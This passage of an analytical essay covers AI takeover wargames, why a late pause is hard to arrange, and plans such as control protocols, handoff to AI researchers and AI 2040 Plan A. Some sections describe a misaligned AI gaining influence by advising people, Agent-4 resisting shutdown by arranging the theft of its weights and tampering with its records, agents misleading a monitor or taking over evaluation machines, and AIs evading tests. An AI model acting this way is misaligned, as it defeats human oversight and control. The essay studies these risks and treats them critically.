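The player attributes the difference to leverage, since the United States has more computing power and more international influence. If the United States proposes a pause and the talks fail, it will probably win the race anyway and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China would lose that race, so it accepts almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes the pause, it has nothing to offer a leader who doesn't care about takeover risk, even if it is ahead on safety and puts all its resources into closing the gap in computing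 power. In the game, it couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought that China could have played more aggressively, and he would like to try the variant again with China seeking a deal early on. But the game starts nine months before superintelligence, when China already trails in computing power and has hardly any time to build a coalition.

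In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American president likewise refuses China's offer of a treaty. The similar outcomes are weak evidence because the same group developed the scenario and the game, but the reasoning can hold without either. A pause needs the consent of whoever expects to win, and a trailing country can only make consenting more attractive or refusing more damaging.

The second game also showed how misalignment might never be discovered, leaving no time to respond. The AI sought power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed its misalignment because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed. The player knew of no good existing tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because realistic test situations are hard to build.

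The AIs gained much of their influence by giving advice. Once AIs are capable enough, everyone who matters needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs used every conflict among the humans to advance their own goals. The player thinks this could amount to a takeover early in the game, while the AI is very good at persuasion but not yet superhuman. Even a misaligned system that follows its written rules and accepts correction could become dangerous in this way, because the people it has influenced may rewrite the rules to suit its values. The response window would then close even though the AI could still be corrected, because the people in charge would no longer want to correct it.

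Some outcomes depended on who controlled the hardware. During a power struggle inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the system prompt, the standing instructions that the AI follows. At another point, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed datacentres and much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, even more important, because a month of its production now equalled a larger share of the remaining computing power.

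The two games differed in more than which country was worried, because the AI player drew new goals for each game and the other players made their own choices each time. With one game of each kind, nobody can tell how much of the difference in outcome came from leverage and how much from the draw or the players. The first game also assumed an unusually capable American government. It suggests that a pause led by the United States could work if such a government existed, but it provides no evidence of how likely that is.

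### Intelligence Rising: racing and coordination

Intelligence Rising has a longer record. Three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, spent almost 200 hours running its 43 games.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to wait because of imminent safety concerns, and no team ever took it. Ignorance of the risks is a poor explanation, because many players came from backgrounds where people know about AI safety, and those who played companies spent a good deal of time convincing governments that the risks were serious. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the companies put most of their research into more capable AI, tried to get governments to pay for safety work, and close to the end hurried to research the safety technologies they lacked.

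More than one team often reached the top of the technology tree on the final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. The total risk in a close race is therefore higher than the risk from any one company. In a hypothetical game where two teams each had a 70% chance of building a safe system, the chance that both systems were safe would be only 49%.

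Like the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, the team about to deploy has incomplete information about its system and a rival close behind. Its choice is easier than the Committee's in one respect, because it faces only a general risk and has no memo with evidence that this particular system has deceived anyone. These games didn't test whether such evidence would have changed the players' minds.

In quite a few games, the side in second place, usually a government together with its national company, attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The attackers often used cyber operations, sometimes to steal the technology rather than destroy it. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events, and it often surprised players late in the game, after years of careful work. Fighting never improved the ending. It destroyed datacentres, led to the loss of safety research and researchers, and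 gave everyone a reason to deploy in a hurry.

Agreements to slow down were rare and tended to break. After teams signed one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it was complying. Cheating was harder when the teams had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated anyway. In one game, Microsoft signed a treaty against pushing the frontier of AI until all the safety research was complete, then carried on in secret. When negotiations began only in the endgame, time pressure usually kept the two governments from finding terms that satisfied both.

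The games that ended well almost always had coordination between states. A pause in AI development before any team reached human-level AI also often helped, because it gave people time to check that their systems were safe. The facilitators admit that such caution is perhaps less realistic. They think the best chances come from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and agreeing on treaties with rigorous verification, though even then the ending typically depended on a dice roll.

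The pauses that helped came while the decisive system was still out of reach, when each team had less to lose by stopping. Once victory was one turn away, no team delayed deployment. This is discouraging for scenarios in which the response window opens only after the leading system is already superhuman at research.

The facilitators also came to think that an agreement has to guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Without that guarantee, a government that sees its rival about to win may conclude that its existence is at stake and attack. The successful pause in the AI Futures Project's game rested on a similar deal, which China accepted because it left China a share of the future.

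The two sets of games differ on China. Players acting as the Chinese government in Intelligence Rising tended to prioritise aligned AI, and when China won the race, the safety risks were often as low as the players could make them. The same priority didn't help in the "Optimal China" game. Intelligence Rising gives the Chinese team several rounds to build up its company, often nationalise it, and gain a decisive advantage in cyber power. The AI Futures game starts nine months before superintelligence, with America well ahead in chips. A cautious country can shape the outcome if the organisers give it enough time and resources.

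In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the American government uses the Defense Production Act to pool the companies' chips, but players of Intelligence Rising very rarely used the law, apparently because the companies had already become too rich and influential. Partnerships between the government and companies were more common, and they often left the companies to decide on the final deployment. Public pressure was also weaker than in the scenario. AI was the deciding issue in a presidential election in only a few games, and only towards the end.

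### What the games can support

The published findings of Intelligence Rising are less exact than the number of games suggests. After each game, facilitators could fill in a form describing the main events and ranking how strongly eleven themes had featured, but forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, the findings depend largely on the memory of three people, who separately wrote down what they had learned and then sorted their notes into clusters together. They report that things happened "often" or "in quite a few games", so readers cannot calculate how frequently a race led to an attack or a treaty failed.

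The finding that no team delayed deployment is more reliable than the others, because a facilitator would probably remember an exception. But it describes how players behave in Intelligence Rising and doesn't show how a real company's board would behave. The same few people ran all 43 games under nearly the same rules, and some games ended before anyone could deploy. If the games had been independent samples of real decisions, the absence of delays would imply a true rate of delay below about 7%, at 95% confidence.

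The rules may explain part of the behaviour. A team that waits on the final turn may lose to one that deploys, and it has no later turn in which to benefit from its caution. Players also know that a bad dice roll won't kill them. A real committee would have much more to lose from an unsafe system, but its members would also have to consider their careers, shareholders and voters. These differences push in opposite directions, and the games don't show which would have the larger effect.

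Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, so their finding that governments are usually slow and reactive partly reflects that design. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously. Actual progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. This supports their choice of subject but doesn't make the players' reactions any more realistic.

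In the AI Futures games, a draw sets the AI's goals, and the range of possible goals reflects the designers' beliefs. If most of those goals are misaligned, AIs will take over in many games, so the number of takeovers isn't evidence that misalignment is likely. Players' choices can show how people respond to a misaligned system once the organisers have assumed that one exists.

The character briefs matter at least as much. A player told to be a worried, competent president will look for a pause, while one with the opposite brief will look for a way to win. In Intelligence Rising, where briefs are looser, the facilitators noticed that Western players were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and that even Americans found it hard to switch between a Democratic and a Republican president. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere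 and eight online. So mostly Western players were guessing how Beijing would act, and the outcomes of both sets of games depend heavily on those guesses.

The players also chose to take part. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually interested in AI risk. Experts may make more realistic moves, but players who already worry about AI could take the danger seriously sooner than a real government would. Their refusal to delay deployment is more notable because one would expect this group to be the most willing to wait.

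Some organisers have begun to recruit the people who would hold these jobs. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated crisis involving AI. The exercises used the "Day After" method of RAND's crisis games, and the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila helped develop them. The officials had to respond to a crisis, not negotiate a pause between rivals.

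Other games represent more interests. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* came out of an early preview of The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix in Berkeley. About 40 players took the roles of AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, venture capitalists and the Chinese government. A larger cast can include investors, whom smaller games tend to leave out, but it also gives the organisers more moves to judge.

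Facilitators have to judge many moves on the spot. One player, who learned about as much from a much shorter game as from an AI Futures game, wished that the simulation could respond accurately to creative strategies instead of depending on how much time the facilitator had for quick decisions. Intelligence Rising has the same weakness, because its facilitators resolved important events differently, including the nationalisation of a company and the safety of an advanced system. They also helped design the game and exchanged experiences along the way, so their impressions are not independent.

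Human players may also find the AI too easy to beat, because a person has to play the superintelligence. Adler pointed out that his plans were probably all worse than what a real one could think of. When a critic proposed strategies that *AI 2027* had left out, a member of the AI Futures Project agreed that they were plausible. He said none had come up in the project's games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. Games can therefore show that a move is possible, but a move's absence from them is only weak evidence that a real AI wouldn't make it.

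Persuasion could bias the games the other way. Since a human player can't demonstrate superhuman persuasion, the organisers have to assume how well it works. The player who compared the two variants wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games. Players of another informal AI game found that the timing of such abilities had a large effect on the rest of the story.

Observers have also questioned how many AIs the games should contain. One argued that future systems will get many of their goals from their users' instructions, so the world will hold thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate aims. An organiser answered that the "Optimal China" game had many factions, but the five largest controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. At one stage, a single company's AIs made up just over half of all AIs.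 If computing power were spread more evenly, AIs with different aims might expose one another, and it would be harder for a misaligned system to take over before anyone noticed.

Both organising teams also have a stake in the subject. Intelligence Rising exists partly to make people aware of catastrophic risk from AI, and the AI Futures Project openly favours slowing down. This doesn't invalidate what they observed, and some of their findings don't help the case for a pause, such as that treaties usually fail and that a worried China loses. Both teams also found, with different rules and time scales, that last-minute attempts to cooperate go badly unless the leading power wants them to work. But the players and organisers come from overlapping circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

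Better evidence would require repeated games that change one thing at a time. The organisers could keep the AI's goals and the starting position the same, play several rounds with a worried America and several with a worried China, and publish every result, including the dull ones. They could then set the start a few months earlier or later, which would show whether China lost because it lacked leverage or because it lacked time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop and run their own games and compare the lessons across countries and kinds of players.

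## The case that a few months can be enough

The games give little reason to plan on slowing down at the last moment. Some safety researchers still think that a developer who discovered misalignment late could fix it with a few well-spent months, though few of them would choose to have so little time. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current path won't provide it. His group, the AI Futures Project, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plans for a slowdown of months are mostly about what a developer should do if nobody agrees to anything better.

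### Why a late slowdown might work

Until a developer catches a model scheming, its researchers have to study substitutes, such as the model organisms in *AI 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project discuss this problem in a draft alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026), another writer's summary, they think that models deliberately trained to scheme may differ so much from real schemers that the results don't transfer at all. Real schemers would probably be the best ones to study, but they try not to get caught. Once researchers catch one, they can look for the point in training where the deception began and test whether a different method prevents it.

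The next step is to repeat the training until it works, a loop Anthropic described on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025. The developer audits a model with many methods in parallel while building it. If there are signs of misalignment, the developer quickly looks for the approximate cause, rewinds the last stage of training as far as necessary and tries again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer changes its plans and explains why alignment seems out of reach.

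Punishing the bad behaviour is riskier than rewinding. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming, writes in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) that punishment might reduce scheming or might only teach the model to hide it better. The loop also works only if people can see the model's faults, which is why OpenBrain accepts a less capable model in exchange for readable reasoning in the slowdown ending.

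The argument is that AI labour can make up for the shortage of time. Hobbhahn imagines a well-protected American project that uses the first AI able to replace a top researcher mainly for safety work. Such a model, he suggests, "would compress 100 years of human AI safety research into less than a year". At 100 years of research per year, three months would yield 25 years' worth. The same reasoning favours slowing down late, because a month's pause yields more safety work when the AIs are better, and the systems under study are closer to the dangerous ones.

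The same AI labour speeds up capability research, so the argument needs a reason why safety would keep up. Greenblatt offers one in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He expects safety work to depend more on thinking and less on computing power than capability work does, so abundant AI labour should help safety more, though this is a guess about research that nobody has done yet.

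Greenblatt also thinks a short lead can help a lot because people don't have to do all the work themselves. They only need to produce AIs that are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The developer could then hand over managing AI development to these AIs, a step he calls deference and the roadmap calls handoff. He guesses that after a good handoff, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with only about a month's lead. But this estimate assumes the handoff succeeds, and his post mostly sets aside how to make sure the first AIs aren't scheming.

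### Plans for spending a lead

The published plans differ in how much time they assume and whose consent they need.

| Plan | Time | Who must agree | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn, January 2025 | a delay of at most three months | the company's leaders | secure the model, keep its reasoning readable and monitor it |
| Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, 2026 | a lead of one to 12 months | leaders of the front-running company who will accept a costly slowdown | control the AIs and get useful safety work out of them, then pause |
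| Redwood Research, February 2026 | a few months of preparation and about one month in hand after the handoff | the developer | rule out scheming, then build tests of the AIs' judgment |
| *AI 2040: Plan A*, July 2026 | ten years | the American and Chinese governments | a verified deal to slow down |

Hobbhahn sets two minimum conditions: the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) must be secure against theft, including by the model itself, and the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be scheming successfully. To keep the model's reasoning readable, he would accept double the running cost in normal use and up to five times where the stakes are high. Company leaders should also agree in advance what evidence would make them pause, and then look for it. That would shorten the argument that takes up OpenBrain's September and October. He admits that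 his plan may be inconsistent, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay for readable reasoning.

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap has a more detailed schedule for this situation, which it calls "Plan C" to distinguish it from worlds with more or less political support. Preparation lasts until AI triples the speed of the labour in AI research. After that, the developer treats its AIs as possible schemers. It uses them for safety research while relying on *control*, which means monitoring and restrictions intended to work even if the AIs try to get around them. Its first priority is to stop the AIs from planting hidden goals in their successors, and its second is to stop them from sabotaging the safety research. Preventing escape is a lower priority because most of the computing power is inside the company.

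The main pause begins when the AIs are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, provided they can be made trustworthy. Greenblatt and Larsen consider pausing earlier in case control fails before that point. But they think it is probably safer, with so short a lead, to accept some early risk of losing control, because that leaves more time to prepare the handoff. They see a better case for slowing down early if the rival advances mainly by stealing the leader's work, since the rival would then slow down too. During the pause, the developer uses most of its lead but saves some for the AIs it hands off to. It also uses AI labour to gain more time, for example by developing ways to verify an international agreement.

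A lead of a few months is still tight under these plans. Greenblatt expects people to need at least a few months to work out how to hand over safely, and the AIs would need about one more month afterwards. OpenBrain's two-month lead would run out before the handoff. OpenBrain also discovers the problem after the point where the roadmap would pause by default. Agent-4 is already better at AI research than any person, whereas Greenblatt would hand over to AIs no more capable than the top human experts.

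Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C "is misaligned AI takeover". They also discuss an option they call "self immolation", in which the leader stops advancing, lets its rivals overtake it and offers them its safety methods. They think chief executives would reject this option. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a playbook from January 2025, avoids that difficulty because its hypothetical developer, Magma, aims only to prevent takeover.

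### What automated safety researchers have achieved

The closest evidence on AI-assisted safety work is an Anthropic study published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each fault, the researchers picked a small, openly available model to repair.

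Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores. Each test's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed, so improving from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test material, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

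For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, but they were often partial. On sycophancy, the full system closed 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from the human ideas didn't change their results. Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison between people and AI direct, because the people had one attempt and got no feedback, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so benefits from lucky scores.

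Their main caveat is that researchers already knew how to measure these faults. A new or rare fault has no benchmark, so the agents would have no way to measure improvement. A discovery like OpenBrain's could provide examples of such a fault. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few transcripts into a realistic test, but they list it as future work.

The agents' speed also depended on short experiments. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. If one round of testing took a week, three months would allow about 13 rounds, however many attempts ran in parallel.

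### When the AI helpers may be misaligned too

The main objection is that a developer in this position would be relying on AIs that may have the same fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways in which automated alignment research could fail. A scheming AI could sabotage it. People and AIs together could fail to find a solution and know that they had failed. Or the research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AIs notice, so the developer wrongly believes the next system is aligned. The paper argues that this last danger remains even if no AI is scheming, because much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks on which people struggle to tell good work from bad.

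The Anthropic study provides little evidence about sabotage. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became the reported method for any fault. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, whereas a schemer would. The monitor also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, like the agents it checked, and a developer that suspected its best model couldn't rely on that model to monitor itself.

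The usual reply is to replace the suspect model with an older or weaker one that people understand better, which assumes that the suspect model doesn't resist. Greenblatt argues that AIs roughly as capable as top human experts are less likely to scheme than smarter ones, easier to oversee, and easier to stop if they do scheme.

One experiment in the Anthropic study offers some support. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one, which used only about 2,400 training examples, raised the early model's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had full alignment training. So a weaker model can do much of this work on a stronger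 one, at least when the two are close in ability and people already know which faults to look for. The early Opus 4.8 was also not hiding anything, as far as anyone knew.

Going back to an older model slows research. If OpenBrain returned in September 2027 to the systems it had in June, its research speed multiplier would fall from 50 to 10. Assuming that safety research speeds up as much as other research, three months would produce two and a half years of ordinary progress instead of twelve and a half.

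Greenblatt thinks the loss matters less than this suggests, because people have to understand and check the work, and they don't get faster. Suppose the checking takes three months and the rest of the work would take people a year. AIs 20 times faster than people would finish their part in 18 days, and AIs 500 times faster would finish it in less than a day. The whole job would take about 109 days with the slower AIs and 92 with the faster ones. His argument is strongest if people check everything. The more of the checking a developer leaves to AIs, the more time it loses by using a slower model, and the more it depends on that model being honest.

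An older model may also make the mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Agent-3 doesn't scheme, but it mostly tries to look good, and its safety research could be wrong in ways that please its supervisors. Greenblatt and Larsen answer that once a developer has ruled out scheming, tests of a model's behaviour become fairly informative, and improving the model against those tests is closer to ordinary engineering. They expect the hardest part to be open-ended conceptual research, where people can't easily check the answers. If the older model isn't good enough at that, the developer has to rely on people alone or return to a more capable model that it trusts less.

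## The case that discovery comes too late and the slowdown must start earlier

Plans for a late slowdown assume that a developer can switch off its best model after losing trust in it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* this is easy. The committee votes, OpenBrain locks the shared memory, and Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity, does nothing to prevent it. Some critics think a system that capable would have acted first. If they are right, the months after a discovery are worth much less than they seem, and the slowdown has to start before there is any misalignment to discover.

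### Would Agent-4 have let people switch it off?

One reader raised this objection with the AI Futures Project in an online discussion of the scenario. A member of the project answered that the group had already considered it and left the story unchanged, because Agent-4's passivity could make sense in several ways. Its abilities might be uneven, making it superb at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to get the result it wanted. The committee might have decided out of Agent-4's sight and locked the memory before it could react. Moving earlier, while people were still collecting evidence, would have been very risky. And if Agent-4 could persuade the company, the story would lead to the scenario's race ending, so the objection might only make the slowdown ending less likely.

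The critic replied that doing nothing was also risky for Agent-4, at least if the slowdown ending has a significant probability, and that Agent-4 seemed to have safer options. The critic also found it unclear how the committee could prepare the lock in secret, since it would have to plan, code and test it while the system responsible for security was watching. The project member conceded that the critic's alternatives were plausible, though he wasn't sure that they carried little risk. No AI player had tried them in the group's games. He called the objection the best the group had received.

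Suppose Agent-4 expects people to shut it down with probability *q* if it does nothing and probability *r* if it resists. Resistance makes a shutdown harder to carry out, but it may also give Agent-4 away. Staying passive makes sense only if *r* is larger than *q*. The committee splits 6–4 in both endings, which suggests that *q* is around a half, so Agent-4 would have to believe that resistance ends in a shutdown more than half the time. If *q* were only 5%, its passivity would be easy to explain, but the slowdown ending would then have only a 5% chance of happening. Agent-4 could also have misjudged the vote, just as it fails to foresee which tasks the noise test will cover.

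The objection affects how long people have to respond. If a system acts as soon as it expects people to act against it, then investigating it, circulating a memo and scheduling a vote all shorten the response window. OpenBrain does these things over more than a month. For readers who agree with the review on MIRI's site that the race ending is the only realistic one, this is another reason to think the October vote comes too late to matter.

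### A scenario in which Agent-4 resists

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story the AI Futures Project published on its blog early that year, is built on this possibility. It came out of a research training programme for AI safety and differs from *AI 2027* in two main ways. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 only one month behind it, and Agent-4 doesn't "go down without a fight".

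The warnings start earlier than in *AI 2027*. In the spring, a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the program faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its logs show that it had identified the risk of an overdose and didn't tell the engineers. After protests, Congress requires the companies to hand over their best models for security tests and spends $1.5 billion on safety research, but nobody slows down. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9% and retrains its model. Its researchers can't rule out that the model has only learned to hide its misbehaviour better, but they deploy it inside the company because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

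OpenBrain's safety researchers circulate their memo about Agent-4 at the end of September, as in the original. This time Agent-4 has prepared for a possible shutdown. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, and nobody at OpenBrain notices. In China the copy joins forces with DeepCent's own misaligned model. A whistleblower leaks the memo on 10 October, and OpenBrain locks the shared memory, but the theft has already happened. OpenBrain therefore has no more than about ten days between the memo and losing control of Agent-4, compared with three months in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

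After the leak, the American government responds better than it does in *AI 2027*. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris model, to test each other under government supervision. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. The results look ambiguous to the human scientists, because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The report on the tests still concludes that a scheming model could probably protect its goals from further training, so the only remedy would be to train a new model by different methods. The White House decides that it can't keep running a system that is more likely than not misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to terminate it. The government acts without proof of misalignment, which OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* gets only after voting to slow down.

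By November the United States has fallen behind China for the first time and does not know why. Agent-4 spreads copies of itself around the world and offers its services to dozens of governments, claiming that America shut it down because it refused to serve American dominance. According to a reader's comment on the story, it ends with a treaty, enforced by a superintelligence again called Consensus-1, that allows Agent-4 up to 25% of the resources of space and the Chinese system up to 50%. Humanity survives and shares the rest, perhaps only a quarter of what it could have had.

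The close race in this story pushes NeuroMorph to deploy a model it doubts, but it also gives the government an independent system that can examine Agent-4 and then replace it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has only older models to fall back on. The story can't show how much either effect matters, because it also makes alignment slightly easier, the government more competent and AI persuasion more important. Agent-4's resistance is an assumption of the story, so it isn't evidence about real systems. The story does show how an order to shut a system down can succeed inside the company and fail everywhere else.

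DeepCent begins the year more than six months behind and ends up ahead, largely because of theft. A developer that plans to use up a lead of several months has to protect its model from theft throughout that time.

### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Theft is also central to the case that Paul Christiano made from 9 to 11 November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 80,000 Hours, which published the lectures, notes that he was speaking only for himself.

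He opened by claiming a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He has no model that yields a probability and calls any number a subjective opinion. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the risk at around 50%. He expects them to go slower, but thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

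Paul Christiano's estimate of the risk has risen quickly. In September, he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview published a week after the first lecture, he said that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

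The change comes from the pace of AI research. Christiano cited a benchmark of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier, and he put the figure at around 40% now. He also said AI had advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the decade before. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks the same could happen in machine learning, which is messier and more limited by computing power but receives far more investment. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data and came to a similar view. Infobae reports that they couldn't publish the results, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

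Christiano sees no evidence that this pace of progress will slow by itself in the next four years, and thinks it reasonably likely to continue for another ten.

He gave several reasons why people may not be able to stop when they want to. Models can tell when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so a developer may not see the problem. A system working against its developer could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quotes him as saying that if a government then tried to reassert control, a person on the street wouldn't know whether AI had caused the trouble, or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI. Anyone who switched off their AI would also be worse off than companies and countries that kept theirs running. The same problem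 arises in the early-2026 scenario, where other governments have reason to take Agent-4 in because they are afraid of falling behind.

Theft makes a late slowdown even harder. Christiano told Patel that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed deploying it for safety reasons, someone would quite likely steal the system or the techniques behind it. The company could then no longer hold back, because it would face a less cautious rival with the same system. He thinks one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome is that the United States concludes further development is unsafe after an adversary already has the technology.

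He therefore wants developers to slow down immediately, "until we actually have the infrastructure to slow down later". By this he means that they would stop training bigger and smarter models, but people would keep using the existing ones. Meanwhile, developers would secure their models and research secrets, and governments would build the ability to notice and respond to danger. He thinks AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that it may already be true that "our brakes are not good enough".

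This is a reply to the main argument for waiting, which is that a month of slowing down yields more safety research when the AIs are better. Suppose a developer has a three-month lead, and a month of slowdown at the end yields as much safety research as ten months now. If there is only a 20% chance that it can still slow down by then, saving the whole lead is worth six of today's months on average (3 × 10 × 0.2). If it instead spends one month now on security, and this raises the chance to 60%, it gets one month's worth now and an average of 12 later (2 × 10 × 0.6), for a total of 13. The early month is worth spending as long as it raises the chance from 20% to more than 25%. These figures are invented. They also treat a failed slowdown as worth nothing, when it could mean a takeover, and accounting for that harm would strengthen the case for acting early.

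In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) agrees that theft could be a much bigger problem than rivals catching up by their own efforts. He thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up that way, even if the top American companies paused for a substantial period. But he doubts that security can solve the theft problem completely. Protecting a model that runs on cloud servers around the world from a hostile state seems impossible to him, and he thinks protecting one that never leaves the company would still be very hard. If he is right, a slowdown meant to last until security is good could go on for a long time.

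Mowshowitz also expects many people to reject the claim that an AI which seizes control of its own evaluation could go on to seize much more. Such a system might stop once it had its high score, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. Christiano's example is the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He says that it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim at full control. Sceptics would point to those exceptions.

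### AI 2040: Plan A

Christiano wants a slowdown that makes a later one possible. *AI 2040: Plan A* goes further, with a schedule that runs for more than a decade. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that three months is too short to solve alignment, so his group tried to design a path on which nobody has to solve it that quickly.

The Japanese technology site ITmedia describes the plan's stages.

| Period | What governments and researchers do | How capable AI may become |
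|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop developing new models and go on using existing ones | no new models |
| by 2030 | Most other countries join them in a consortium that manages AI development | no new models at first |
| 2030–2035 | AI and robots gradually take over about 85% of labour, and the economy grows by around 100% a year | about the level of top human experts |
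| 2035–2039 | Researchers learn to train honest AIs reliably and to verify that they have succeeded | the same cap |
| from 2040 | Governments relax the limits, and AIs that have passed the checks help to check their successors | superintelligence |

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the agreement begins with each country publicly declaring its computing infrastructure. The whole world pauses new training runs, probably by verifying that the chips do only inference, which means running finished models. After long negotiations, the companies may train models again, but under rules that prohibit a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI faster and faster. They must publish how they train and align their models. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. The American government pays every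 citizen a dividend from AI and robot income, which reaches about $1 million a year by 2035.

Plan A avoids the late decision that OpenBrain's committee faced, when it had to judge a model already superhuman at research, on disputed evidence and with a rival close behind. The plan limits capability whether or not anyone has caught a model scheming. Governments impose the limit while people can still hope to control the systems. If a company stops to investigate a false alarm, the delay is a few months out of ten years, and the company doesn't lose its place because its rival is a party to the agreement.

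The plan's AIs need not be aligned during this time. As a critical essay points out, the plan concedes in a footnote that the AIs of the 2030s would steer the world elsewhere if they could. The cap is meant to prevent this, but it works better against sudden takeover than against gradual influence. The player who compared two of the AI Futures Project's games thought that AIs could gain decisive influence as advisers before their persuasion became superhuman, and a cap at the level of top experts would allow that. By 2035 the economy would also depend on AI for most of its work, so switching AI off would be extremely costly even if it had grown no smarter.

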